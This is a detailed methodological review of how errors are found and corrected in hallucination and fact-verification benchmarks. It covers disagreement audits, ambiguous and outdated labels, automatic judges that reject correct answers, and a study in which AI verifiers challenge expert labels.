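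This review also started from disagreements, the 1,546 answers (58%) on which a language model auditor's judgement differed from the original annotation. Two of the authors reviewed each one independently and settled their differences by discussion. They marked hallucinations in 676 answers that previously had none marked. If they cleared no other answers, the ratio of 1.68 implies that the share of answers labelled as containing a hallucination rose from about 37% to about 62%.

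It is hard to tell how independent the reviewers were, because the paper gives 1,546 both as the number of answers the auditor flagged and as the number whose annotations changed. Taken literally, this means the reviewers changed the annotation of every flagged answer, so the auditor was right to flag them all. By contrast, the models in Nahum and colleagues' study were wrong in more than half of the disputes. Either the paper's wording is imprecise or the reviewers followed the auditor very closely, and the paper mentions no blinding that would have prevented them from doing so.

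Some of the new hallucinations are clearly errors. One source reported that 100 people had fallen ill, 95 passengers and five crew, and the answer changed this to 100 passengers and five crew. Another source named a plaintiff "Joe Doe", and the answer changed the name to "John Doe". Others are errors only on a strict reading. A source called a country the easiest place from which to enter its neighbor, and the answer called it a "common route". Unsupported generalizations like this one and inferences stated as fact account for 1,988 of the 3,540 new passages (56%). A more lenient annotator could reasonably have accepted some of them.

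A single marked passage makes a whole answer count as hallucinated, so a slightly stricter standard can greatly increase the number of hallucinated answers. Seo and colleagues reviewed 100 single statements from RAGTruth as part of a larger collection. They set seven aside as ambiguous and found no net increase in unsupported statements. The comparison is rough because they had first removed statements that seemed unverifiable, and because long answers have more places for an error. Still, two groups of researchers re-examined the same dataset and formed quite different impressions of its labels.

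The company Blue Guardrails supports the stricter view. For RAGTruth++, it had two annotators independently re-annotate 408 of the answers, and the number of hallucinated passages rose from 86 to 865. The original annotators clearly missed many things that a careful reader can find, but it is less clear how many of these were mistakes under the original instructions and how many follow from a new definition of a hallucination.

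### The items that nobody rechecked

Yu and colleagues also inspected a random 70 of the 1,129 answers on which the auditor and the original annotation agreed. They report an accuracy above 98%, which means they found at most one error. With one error in 70, the error rate among all 1,129 could still be as high as 6.6% at 95% confidence, or about 75 answers. That is small compared with the 676 answers that gained a hallucination, so undetected errors among the agreements probably don't change the overall result here.

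The other studies provide no such check. Seo and colleagues did not recheck the roughly 1,050 items on which all four models matched the label, and Nahum and colleagues did not recheck the 458 on which their models agreed with it. The error rates they report are therefore minimums, assuming the experts ruled correctly, and don't measure how many errors the models and labels share.

Chen and colleagues' data show how large this hidden part can be. They had a language model label the answers in their benchmark, and its labels matched the human ones only 74.9% of the time. They then tested several detectors against both sets of labels. One detector, the same model with three examples added to its instructions, scored 93.0% against the model's labels but 73.8% against the human ones. If a maintainer had published the model's labels and audited only the items where this detector disagreed with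 them, the audit would have covered 7% of the items. About 25% had wrong labels, so the audit would have missed at least seven in ten of the wrong labels.

This is an extreme case because the labels and the verdicts came from the same model. With human labels there is usually more to find, but what an audit finds still depends on which model is used to flag labels for review. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo with a version of MiniCheck on 14 sets of statements and documents. The two had nearly the same average accuracy, 76.2% and 77.4%, with supported and unsupported statements weighted equally. Yet on five of the sets, fewer than half of the statements that at least one model rejected were rejected by both.

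On ExpertQA, for example, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the statements labeled as supported and rejected 53% of those labeled as unsupported, and MiniCheck's figures were nearly the reverse. An audit of GPT-4 Turbo's disagreements would reopen almost half of the "unsupported" labels and a third of the "supported" ones. An audit of MiniCheck's would do roughly the opposite, so the two audits would lead to different conclusions about what is wrong with the dataset. Using several models, as Nahum and colleagues and Seo and colleagues did, widens the search but still misses wrong labels that all the models agree with.

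### One verifier against three benchmarks

Huang and colleagues instead used disagreements to evaluate their own verifier, DeepFact-Eval, an AI agent that searches the literature and reads whole documents. It matched the labels on 84.6% of the items they used from SciFact, 55% from ExpertQA and 82.0% from Factcheck-Bench. They audited the mismatches and concluded that most were not verifier errors.

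SciFact allowed the most careful audit because it stores evidence for its labels. Huang and colleagues ran DeepFact-Eval on the 188 validation items labeled "supports" or "refutes", and it disagreed with 29 of the labels. The reviewers decided that the abstract didn't justify the label in 12 of these cases. For the other 17, subject experts compared SciFact's rationale and abstract with DeepFact-Eval's rationale and the abstract it had found, without being told which was which. The experts sided with the label in six cases and with DeepFact-Eval in four, and were not confident enough to decide the other seven.

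Huang and colleagues assumed that the verifier would be right in the same 40% of all 17 cases, or about seven. Adding these seven and the 12 mismatches to the 159 original matches gives 178 out of 188, the published 94.7%. Other ways of treating these 29 cases give different scores.

| Treatment of the disagreements | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all the original labels | 159 of 188 | 84.6% |
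| Credit the verifier only with the 4 cases it won | 163 of 188 | 86.7% |
| Credit the 12 evidence mismatches as well | 175 of 188 | 93.1% |
| Also assume it wins 40% of the undecided cases (published estimate) | 178 of 188 | 94.7% |
| Credit the 12 mismatches and leave out the 7 undecided cases | 175 of 181 | 96.7% |
| Credit the 12 mismatches and all 7 undecided cases | 182 of 188 | 96.8% |

The seven undecided cases move the score by less than four points. The 40% is a weak basis for an estimate because it comes from only ten cases, all of which the experts could decide. The 12 mismatches have a larger effect, accounting for more than six points, and whether the verifier deserves credit for them depends on what a mismatch proves.

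One SciFact claim, labeled true, says that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer, but its abstract supports this only for common variants of the gene. DeepFact-Eval rejected the claim because the wider literature treats CHEK2 as a gene that moderately raises the risk, and the reviewers changed the label to false. DeepFact-Eval's verdict is correct even if only the abstract counts, because Huang and colleagues had merged "refuted" and "unsupported" into one verdict, and the abstract doesn't support such a broad claim.

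The same reasoning can count against the verifier. One SciFact claim, labeled refuted, states that bone marrow cells contribute to adult macrophage compartments (macrophages are immune cells). The reviewers found that the abstract covers only a particular setting after a transplant, and they changed the label to true because general immunology supports the claim. But the abstract doesn't support the claim just because it fails to refute it, so by SciFact's own standard "unsupported" would still be the right verdict and DeepFact-Eval would still be wrong. Huang and colleagues don't report how many of the 12 mismatches are of each kind, so the score could be anywhere between about 87% and 97%.

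The ExpertQA results look more decisive. Huang and colleagues sampled 100 sentences that ExpertQA's annotators had marked "definitely correct" and 100 marked "definitely incorrect", and their verifier, DeepFact-Eval, disagreed with 90 of the labels. The researchers set aside 14 of those 90 sentences as unverifiable and gave experts a random 30 of the remaining 76, without showing them the label or the verdict. The experts agreed with the verifier on 28 and with the label on two. If that rate held for all 76, the verifier's accuracy would rise from 55% to about 90% if the 14 unverifiable sentences are counted as errors, or to about 97% if they are excluded.

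A result of 28 out of 30 is too lopsided to be chance. But the experts could use search engines and language models, so even with blinding they may have relied on the same kinds of sources and systems that produced the verifier's verdict. The reviewers also applied "unverifiable" inconsistently. They set aside a sentence advising the user to narrow down the question, but marked as true a sentence advising readers to verify that their website is safe.

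The published figures for Factcheck-Bench are hard to reconcile. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 36 of 200 labels. The authors did the re-annotation themselves and attributed 32 of the disagreements to annotation noise. Crediting the verifier with all 32 would give 196 out of 200, or 98.0%, but the paper reports 93.0%, or 186 out of 200, which means crediting it with only 22. Perhaps the other ten were claims for which the authors accepted neither verdict, such as one that China's Olympic success since the 1980s has been "remarkable", but the paper doesn't say so. It also describes the method as blinded re-annotation in one place and as manual inspection in another.

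All three audits support the view that many of DeepFact-Eval's apparent errors were errors in the benchmarks. They are much less reliable as measures of DeepFact-Eval's accuracy, because the team that built the verifier decided how to treat unclear cases and did not recheck any items where the verifier matched the label.

### Sorting a disagreement step by step

These methods suggest asking a series of questions about each disputed item in a set order, because an early answer can make later questions pointless. For example, if the item is a piece of advice, experts can't usefully vote on whether it is true.

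1. **Can anyone verify the claim?** An annotator reads the claim with whatever context the benchmark supplies, but without the label or the verdict. If it is only advice, opinion or a fragment with an unclear "this", neither the label nor the model is wrong and the item needs rewriting or removal. Seo and colleagues had a language model do this screening from the statement alone, before any scoring. It removed about 42% of their items, which is a lot, and probably included statements that the accompanying document would have made clear.

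2. **Does the stored evidence entail the label?** If it doesn't, the label is faulty, but this doesn't yet make the model right. The new label has to follow from the same kind of evidence as the old one. In a benchmark that checks claims against a given document, the correct replacement may be "not enough information". If newer studies have overturned the evidence, the item is outdated, which calls for a different repair.

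3. **Is more than one reading fair?** Two annotators answer this separately, before they see the model's argument. They write down each reading and the verdict that goes with it. If the readings lead to different verdicts, the item is ambiguous and no vote between the two verdicts will settle it.

4. **What do blinded experts say?** Experts label the remaining items afresh, with some undisputed items mixed in, and state how confident they are. They should not use a language model related to the one under test. If they confirm the label, the disagreement is a genuine verification failure. If they confirm the model's verdict, the maintainers correct the label and record the reason.

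5. **What remains unresolved?** Some cases will stay open because the experts disagree or lack confidence. The maintainers keep these in a category of their own and report the score twice, with every open case counted against the model and then with every open case counted in its favor.

The CHEK2 claim would pass the first question and stop at the second, where annotators could label it "unsupported" without an expert in genetics. The claim about China's Olympic success would stop at the first question, or at the third if the annotators thought "remarkable" had a definite meaning. For SciFact's 29 disagreements, the fifth step would have produced a range of 93.1% to 96.8% if the verifier deserved credit for all 12 mismatches. That range is more informative than 94.7% alone.

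### What to do with ambiguous items

Researchers disagree about how to handle ambiguous items. Seo and colleagues removed all 159 ambiguous items from their main benchmark. In 38% of them, the document was incomplete or indirect, such as giving only part of a person's name when the statement gave the full name. Another 30% used words with more than one meaning, 20% required knowledge from outside the document, and 10% depended on how precise a number had to be, as when a document gives 1000.3 and a statement gives 1000.

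Removing ambiguous items makes the score easier to interpret, since a lost point then means an error rather than a different reading. But Seo and colleagues looked for ambiguity only where a model had disputed the label. Equally ambiguous items on which the models happened to match the label stayed in and still count as correct, which makes the models look better than they are. Removal also makes the benchmark less like the real task. The documents people check often contain incomplete names and rounded numbers, and users may want to know how a verifier handles them.

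Another option is to give ambiguous items their own label. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for 750 summaries by ten language models. Most of the summaries were chosen because automatic detectors disagreed about them. Besides "consistent" and "unwanted", annotators could mark a passage "questionable" if people might reasonably differ over whether it was a hallucination, or "benign" if it was clearly not in the source but was true or sensible enough for a reader to accept.

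These labels preserve information that a yes-or-no label would lose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third among the ten models when only unwanted hallucinations counted. It fell to fourth when questionable ones counted too, and to seventh when benign ones were also included. Most of the drop came from the benign passages because the model had added a lot of harmless material that was absent from the source.

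Annotators don't agree on what is ambiguous. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Bao and colleagues report 0.749 for the "consistent" and "unwanted" labels, but 0.582 when "questionable" was a separate category and "benign" counted as consistent. They take this drop as a sign that the extra labels are needed. It also means that another group of annotators would put different summaries in the "questionable" category. Computing a score then requires deciding how to count the ambiguous passages. To test hallucination detectors, Bao and colleagues counted questionable passages as hallucinations, so a detector that accepted one was marked wrong.

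Högberg and colleagues go further and object to the idea of a single correct label. They argue that differences between annotators often reflect real ambiguity or different backgrounds, and they recommend creating several sets of reference labels for the same problem and evaluating systems on each. In one of their examples, a system classified the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy, and a retrained version classified it into five types with 92% accuracy. Which set of labels is right depends on what the map will be used for.

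This works well when the labels differ because of a choice that someone can state. SciFact could have one set of labels for what each abstract supports and another for what the wider literature supports, and the macrophage claim would no longer be a problem. It works less well when an annotator has made a mistake. Chen and colleagues' trained annotators were wrong nearly a quarter of the time when they worked alone, so a dissenting vote is often an error, and if a benchmark treated every such vote as valid, verifiers that made the same error would not be penalized. Högberg and colleagues accept that some variation is due to inattention or lack of expertise, but the votes alone aren't enough to tell which disagreements have those causes.

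The written reasons behind the votes can help identify ambiguous items. A dissent based on a second reading of the claim is a reason to treat the item as ambiguous, but one based on overlooking a sentence in the document is not. If the maintainers publish the individual judgements with these reasons, users can remove the ambiguous items, score them separately or compare verifiers under each reading. Seo and colleagues made part of this possible by releasing their 159 ambiguous items as a separate dataset, GrayFacts, with the original labels attached.

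## Outdated answers and automatic labels that reject correct responses

Some stored answers were correct when annotators wrote them but are now wrong because the facts have changed. In other cases, the stored answer is correct, but the program that compares a system's response with it rejects a correct response. A review that checks labels against their original evidence can miss both problems.

### How many answers have expired

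The 2023 question set SelfAware includes a question about which country has the largest population, with China as the stored answer. India now has the largest population, so a model that answers "India" is marked wrong. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how common such cases are in SelfAware and four older question sets.

They first had a language model pick out the time-sensitive questions, meaning those with a factual answer that can change. In a check on 150 questions, the model found every question that people considered time-sensitive, but about one in six of its picks were not. In July 2025, their program searched Wikipedia and then the wider web for the current answer to each selected question, and a language model wrote an answer from the results. A language model then judged whether the stored and current answers stated the same fact. The dataset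 drift score is the share of time-sensitive questions for which the two answers differ. Multiplying it by the share of all questions that are time-sensitive gives the last column of the table.

| Benchmark | Year | Time-sensitive questions | Drift score | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
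| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

The drift scores for BoolQ and Natural Questions are probably wrong, because they conflict with the model results in the same paper. On BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 77.8% of the time-sensitive questions. That answer differed from the stored one on 17.1% of the questions and matched it on the other 60.7%, so at most 39.3% of the stored answers can be out of date. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini matched only the current answer in 24.1% of cases and only the stored answer in 11.0%, so the stored and current answers must differ in at least 35.1%. Both published scores are also identical, to the second decimal place, to the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B on the same questions, which looks like a copying error. The model results imply that about 4% to 5% of all BoolQ answers are out of date, and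 at least 3.6% of those in Natural Questions.

Even the other scores are probably too high. When annotators checked 105 of the retrieved answers, about 10% were wrong. A wrong retrieved answer will usually differ from the stored one, so it looks like drift. Allowing for this lowers TriviaQA's score from 37% to about 30% and SelfAware's from 28% to about 20%. The drift score also doesn't separate answers that have expired from those that were wrong from the start.

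### Which models lose points

Jiang and colleagues use two measures for the effect on models. The evaluation misleading rate is the share of time-sensitive questions on which a model gives the current answer but loses the point because the stored answer is old. The temporal alignment gap compares the model's match with current and stored answers:

$$\text{TAG} = \text{share matching the current answer} - \text{share matching the stored answer}$$

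Answers that match both cancel out. The gap is therefore the misleading rate minus the share of questions on which the model gets credit for an outdated answer.

On TruthfulQA's time-sensitive questions, GPT-4o-mini matched 51.3% of the current answers and 35.6% of the stored ones, a gap of 15.6 points. These questions make up a fifth of the benchmark, so updating the answers would raise the model's overall score by about 3.1 points. Jiang and colleagues also calculate an adjustment from the misleading rate alone, which would add 4.5 points. This estimate is too high because it restores the points the model lost unfairly without removing the ones it gained unfairly, a fault that disagreement audits share.

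Updating the stored answers would lower some models' scores. Llama-3-8B matched 25.0% of the current answers on TruthfulQA and 32.5% of the stored ones, so its overall score would fall by about 1.5 points and GPT-4o-mini's lead over it would grow by 4.5 points. On TriviaQA, where few questions are time-sensitive, GPT-4o-mini would gain less than 0.2 points. The gap was positive in 28 of the 40 model-benchmark combinations. All eight models date from 2023 or 2024. Newer models, or models that search the web, would presumably give the current answer more often and lose more points to old labels.

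BoolQ is a special case because each question comes with a passage. When Jiang and colleagues showed the models these passages, all eight matched the stored answers more often than the current ones. GPT-4o-mini matched current answers more often by 4.4 points without the passages, but stored answers more often by 14.9 points with them. Jiang and colleagues treat this as outdated passages misleading the models, but BoolQ began as a reading test, in which models are supposed to answer from the passage. Its labels are out of date only when researchers use them to test knowledge of the world.

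### Putting a date on an answer

Maintainers could plan their rechecks if they knew which answers were likely to expire. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts 4,031 questions into twelve classes by how soon the answer is expected to change, from "within an hour" to "never". The US president changes every few years, for example, while the chemical symbol for gold stays the same. The expected pace is steady for 2,910 of the questions, but for the other 1,121 it depends on circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table changes often during the Games and not at all between them, so no fixed review interval suits that question.

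These classes are a language model's estimates, and nobody has compared them with observed changes. In a check on 240 questions, the majority choice of three graduate students matched the dataset's class 76% of the time and came within one class 81% of the time. That agreement is good enough for deciding which questions to recheck first, but not for declaring an answer expired without looking it up.

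Putting a date in the question avoids most of the problem of outdated answers. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, wrote 3,511 questions about who held a post or owned an organization in a given year. They took the answers from Wikidata, a public database that records when each holder started and finished. They kept only years with a single holder, so "Carney" will always be the right answer to who chaired the Bank of England in 2014.

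The recorded histories also help distinguish outdated answers from invented ones. One model named Tuchel as the coach of the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, when the coach was Luis Enrique. Tuchel had held the job earlier, so the answer was outdated. A name that matches no recorded holder may be invented, although Elbadry and colleagues note that it can also reflect a gap in Wikidata or an unrecognized spelling. Maintainers could check their own stored answers the same way. A stored answer has probably expired if it matches an earlier holder, and may always have been wrong if it matches no recorded holder.

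### When the evidence changes

It is harder to assign dates to scientific claims because the evidence can change while the facts stay the same. One SciFact claim is that ADHD medication does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events. In the abstract used as evidence, current users had 0.83 times the risk of non-users, so "true" was a fair label.

Huang et al. cite a 2011 study by Habel et al. for this earlier finding. Huang et al.'s verifier rejected the claim because newer studies, such as Zhang et al. (2024), suggest that the risk grows with the length of treatment. SciFact's annotators could not have read the 2024 study because the dataset came out in 2020.

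The newer evidence casts doubt on the label but doesn't clearly overturn it. Besides high blood pressure, the verifier cited cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, which is harder to dismiss as not "serious". Huang and colleagues define a claim as "supported" only if no equally credible source contradicts any part of it, and as "inconclusive" if the evidence conflicts without a clear resolution. "Inconclusive" therefore seems a safer label than "false" for a benchmark that covers the whole literature.

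A label based on published studies needs the date of its evidence. "Supported by studies published up to 2020" remains correct whatever later studies find, and maintainers can add a second entry for evidence up to 2024. Without dates, a verifier that has read the newer studies can lose a point for reporting a real conflict. After the label is updated, a verifier restricted to older papers can lose a point for judging those papers correctly.

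Updating this label also differs from correcting a mistake. SciFact's CHEK2 label was wrong from the start, so correcting it means withdrawing the old label and recalculating the scores that relied on it. The ADHD label was a reasonable summary of the evidence in 2020, so a verifier that accepted the claim at that time deserved its point, even if later research shows that the drugs were harmful all along. If the maintainers record both cases as "label changed", readers can't tell which older scores were unfair.

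### Matching the reference and being correct

A program that compares responses with stored answers can give a wrong verdict even when the stored answer is current and accurate. Suppose the stored answer is "Paris" and a model answers "Paris, which lies on the Seine". The addition is true, but the program may reject the response because the stored answer does not support it. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) studied how often automatic labelers reject such answers.

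They distinguish two rules for calling an answer a hallucination. Let *R* be the reference answers and *c* any claim in the model's answer. Under reference faithfulness, the answer is a hallucination if it contains a claim that *R* does not support:

$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \quad \text{if, for some } c,\; R \not\models c$$

Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination only if a claim contradicts *R* or is a specific statement that is untrue:

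$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \quad \text{if, for some } c,\; R \models \neg c \;\text{ or }\; (c \text{ is specific and untrue})$$

The two rules give the same label to "Paris", "Lyon", and "Paris, which lies on the Rhine". They give different labels to "Paris, which lies on the Seine", which is a hallucination under the first rule and correct under the second.

To see which rule automatic labelers follow, Valjakka and colleagues drew 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA and collected answers from three small language models. One person labeled all 900 answers for factual correctness, consulting outside sources where the reference was not enough. A second person independently labeled 300 of them, and the two agreed well (a kappa of 0.81). The first person labeled 499 answers as correct and 401 as containing a hallucination.

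The three simpler labelers made different kinds of error. A strict entailment model, which accepts an answer only if the reference implies it, rejected 468 of the 499 correct answers and accepted six wrong ones. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, rejected 63 correct answers and accepted 195 wrong ones. BERTScore, which compares texts by numerical representations of their meaning, rejected 146 correct answers and accepted 123 wrong ones.

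ROUGE-L's leniency depends on its threshold. Valjakka and colleagues tuned the threshold to the human labels and got values between 0.03 and 0.07. They list earlier studies of hallucination detectors that set it at 0.3 or 0.5. Thresholds that high would wrongly reject many more of these fairly wordy answers.

They also tested seven language models as judges. Each judge labeled every answer twice, once under instructions that reflected the first rule and once under instructions that explained the difference between a missing detail and a contradiction. These are the totals for the three answering models combined.

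| Judge | Faithfulness instructions: correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Factual instructions: correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 4 | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 15 | 58 | 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 172 | 50 | 65 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 43 | 54 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 278 | 48 | 95 | 122 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 181 | 61 | 51 | 136 |
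| Llama-3-8B | 216 | 108 | 26 | 260 |

Under the faithfulness instructions, every judge rejected more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were the two most capable judges, but GPT-5.4 rejected the most correct answers of all seven and Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the fewest. A more capable judge can therefore still reject correct answers if its instructions state the wrong rule. The factual instructions reduced total errors for all seven judges, but with them Llama-3-8B accepted 260 of the 401 wrong answers.

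The factual instructions were also more detailed, which could have explained the improvement. Valjakka and colleagues ruled this out for GPT-5-mini by testing a detailed version of the faithfulness instructions and a short version of the factual ones. Only the change of rule made a measurable difference. In another test, they deleted true but unrequested details from a set of answers, and the share of correct answers that the judge rejected fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. These details therefore caused more than half of the rejections.

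The cases counted here are errors only if the benchmark is meant to measure factual correctness. When the task is to summarize a supplied document, the user may want additions that the document doesn't support to be rejected.

### Checking "unsupported" verdicts by hand

Long answers often have no stored reference. VeriScore, a widely used automatic measure, splits an answer into claims, searches the web for each and labels it supported or unsupported. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers checked 300 of these labels. They drew 50 claims from each of six models, balanced supported and unsupported labels, and judged the claims independently without seeing VeriScore's labels. The sample wasn't limited to disputed labels, so it could also reveal mistakes that a disagreement audit would miss.

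On the claims where the two people agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. If those rates held generally and VeriScore accepted 35 of an answer's 100 claims, about 57 of the 100 would actually be supported (34 of the accepted claims and 23 of the rejected ones). This correction is rough because the rates leave out the 22% of claims on which the two people disagreed, which were probably harder to judge.

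Even the 65% overstates the accuracy of the "unsupported" label if readers take "unsupported" to mean "false". Amatya and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported when the evidence did not settle it, so some of the confirmed rejections may be true claims for which nobody found a source. VeriScore likewise gives a true claim without retrieved evidence the same label as a false one. The labels also depend heavily on the source. When Amatya and colleagues checked claims in biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about twenty points for models that wrote long answers, and the models' ranking changed.

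The same pattern appeared in a separate filter that removes claims irrelevant to the question. The annotators' shared judgements agreed with the filter on 99% of the claims it kept as relevant, but on only 55% of those it removed as irrelevant.

### What a revised label can repair

One can locate the fault by asking whether the scoring program would still reject the response if the stored answer were correct and up to date. For the population question it would not, so the fault is in the stored answer. Replacing "China" with "India" fixes that item until the ranking changes again, and adding a year to the question fixes it permanently. The ADHD label also needs only a dated entry, once the maintainers have decided whether it refers to one abstract or to the whole literature. Audit-then-score suits both cases because a challenger can dispute a particular stored verdict with newer evidence.

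It does little for the answer about Paris and the Seine, where the stored answer is already right. Maintainers could add the longer version to the accepted answers, but the next model will mention a different true detail. The scoring rule has to change so that an answer loses a point for extra information only if that information is false or contradicts the reference. With that rule in its instructions, GPT-5.4 rejected 305 fewer correct answers using the same stored references. It also accepted 43 more wrong ones, so developers need to test a new rule on human-labeled answers for both kinds of error.

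VeriScore produces a new verdict for each claim in each answer, so correcting the verdicts in an audited sample does not correct those on later answers. A separate "no evidence found" verdict would at least keep claims from being counted as false because evidence is missing. Developers who keep the two existing verdicts can use a human-checked sample to estimate how many rejected claims are actually supported, but they need a new sample when the models, topics or evidence source change.

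## A controlled experiment in challenging and revising labels

Letting verifiers challenge labels improves a benchmark only if the auditors mostly rule correctly. Their accuracy is hard to measure on an ordinary benchmark, where the disputed labels are the only answers available. Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers among the claims that experts had to check, so they could measure how accurate the experts' labels were before any challenge and after each of three rounds of challenges.

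### The reports, the experts and the three labels

The experts were PhD students, each with at least one first-author publication in the field they checked. The team chose students over senior researchers because faculty members in a pilot were often less attentive to fine details. Each expert wrote six research questions in their own specialty. Three deep research systems, from OpenAI, Google and an open-source project, each wrote two reports in response. The expert then kept one report from each system, choosing the one they felt most confident checking.

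The test set has 15 reports from five fields: control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each expert had three reports, so there were five experts.

A report can contain hundreds of claims, so the team sampled about 40 from each, favoring those that were central to the report's argument or that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. The resulting test set has 621 claims, 143 of which had known answers. Another 323 claims from five computer science reports, which the team's own annotators checked, serve as a validation set. Together the 944 claims form DeepFact-Bench.

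Each claim is a whole sentence labeled "supported", "contradictory" or "inconclusive". To be labeled "contradictory", a sentence must have at least one part that a reliable source refutes and that no equally strong evidence supports. For example, one report said that positive emotions such as hope had a correlation of 0.798 with student engagement, but the study that figure came from had not separated positive emotions from negative ones.

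"Inconclusive" covers sentences that the evidence neither supports nor refutes. For example, a report on construction scheduling called reinforcement learning the most promising approach for unpredictable conditions. Recent reviews described it as promising, but they contained few direct comparisons with the alternatives.

Experts can find it hard to tell "contradictory" from "inconclusive". One statement said that a 2024 trial found 75% of US participants preferred an injectable HIV-prevention drug to daily pills, and an expert labeled it "contradictory". The expert noted that the cited press release doesn't mention the trial and that the trial was not due to finish until December 2025. But researchers often publish interim results, so these reasons fit "inconclusive" better. The mistake, if it is one, doesn't affect any verifier's score, because the scoring merges the two labels into "unsupported".

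### Claims with known answers

The 143 claims with known answers are called micro-golds. The team made 120 of them by planting an error in a real sentence from a report. Besides swapping citations in the report on antibiotic resistance, they changed a statement that about one soil bacterium in 1,000 carries a resistance gene to one in 300. In a report on language learning, they changed perseverance from "among the factors" behind better listening scores to the primary factor.

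The other 23 micro-golds are true. Each is a narrow claim, such as a single statistic, with an explicit citation. A language model first checked that the citation supported the claim, and a person then confirmed it.

Planting errors takes much less work than finding them, because the team only has to confirm that the change made the sentence false. But planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. A careful reader could expose all three examples above by opening the cited papers. The team's list of common errors in deep research reports also includes leaving out contrary evidence, which a reader can't discover from the cited source.

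Micro-golds made up about a quarter of the claims each expert saw. The experts knew that some claims were hidden tests and that full payment depended on passing them, but they did not know which ones.

### How audit-then-score works

At round *t*, the benchmark stores four things for each claim *i*: the sentence, the report it came from, a label *y* and a rationale *ρ*. The system under test, called the challenger, reads the sentence and the report and returns its own verdict *ŷ* and rationale *ρ̂*. If the verdict matches the label, nothing happens. If it differs, the auditor compares the two rationales, and the entry for the next version is

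$$\left(y_i^{(t+1)}, \rho_i^{(t+1)}\right) = \begin{cases} (\hat{y}_i, \hat{\rho}_i) & \text{if } \hat{y}_i \neq y_i^{(t)} \text{ and the auditor accepts} \\ \left(y_i^{(t)}, \rho_i^{(t)}\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Only then does the challenger receive its score, based on the new labels.

One published example shows what such a dispute involves. A report stated that "some research proposes training dedicated reward models" (models that predict which outputs people will prefer) for judging long texts, and cited a 2025 paper. The dispute would proceed as follows.

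1. The benchmark holds the label "contradictory". Its rationale is that the cited paper credits the idea to an earlier work, which in fact trained no such model and used existing language models as judges.
2. The challenger finds the 2025 paper, reads the sentence that credits the earlier work with a reward model, and returns "supported".
3. The verdicts differ, so the challenger's rationale goes to the auditor along with the stored one.
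4. The auditor sees that the stored rationale traces the claim back to the original work while the challenger's stops at a second-hand description, and rejects the challenge.
5. The label stays the same and the challenger loses a point.

If the auditor had accepted, the new label and rationale would have replaced the old ones and the challenger would have gained the point. "Inconclusive" seems a better label than either verdict. The claim is only that some research proposes such models, and one mistaken citation doesn't prove that no such research exists. But under the formal rule, the auditor can choose only between the two disputed verdicts. The experts in the study could revise a verdict as well as accept or reject it.

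### Three rounds of challenges

In Round 0, the experts labeled all 621 claims without help from an agent. In each later round, a stronger AI agent challenged the labels and the same experts acted as auditors. The first agent was SmolAgents, a general-purpose agent that can search the web. The second and third were versions of DeepFact-Eval, the team's own verifier, running on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 respectively.

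DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report to work out what a sentence means. It then plans up to five searches, summarizes the documents it finds, and asks follow-up questions about details the summaries left out. If the evidence is still insufficient, it runs a second set of searches before giving a verdict.

| Round | Challenger | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on micro-golds |
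|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents (GPT-4.1) | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The experts were right about 87 of the 143 micro-golds at first and 130 at the end. To test whether a few unusual reports explained the improvement, the team drew 15 reports at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the accuracies. They did this 20,000 times. The gain from Round 2 to Round 3 was 4.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 7.9. (The table implies 5.6 points; the two figures differ by one claim.)

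That interval is probably too narrow. The method treats the reports as independent, but each expert checked three of them, so one unusually careful or careless expert affects a fifth of the data.

The whole project took more than 400 expert hours, including the work of the team's own annotators. If the test set had taken 400 hours, a Round 0 label would have taken about 25 minutes on average, and a Round 3 ruling about seven or eight. Huang and colleagues argue from these figures that auditing adds little to the expert time that any expert benchmark requires once. But the three audit rounds took about half as long as the original labeling, which is a substantial amount of extra time for a large benchmark.

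### A test made mostly of false claims

Someone who answered "unsupported" to every micro-gold would be correct on 120 of the 143, or 83.9%. That is more accurate than the experts were alone or after the first round of auditing.

Nobody would label a whole benchmark this way, since roughly 60% of the test claims are supported. But the comparison shows that the micro-golds mainly measure how readily experts reject false claims. If the experts became more suspicious from round to round, their accuracy on the micro-golds would rise even if they also began to reject true claims.

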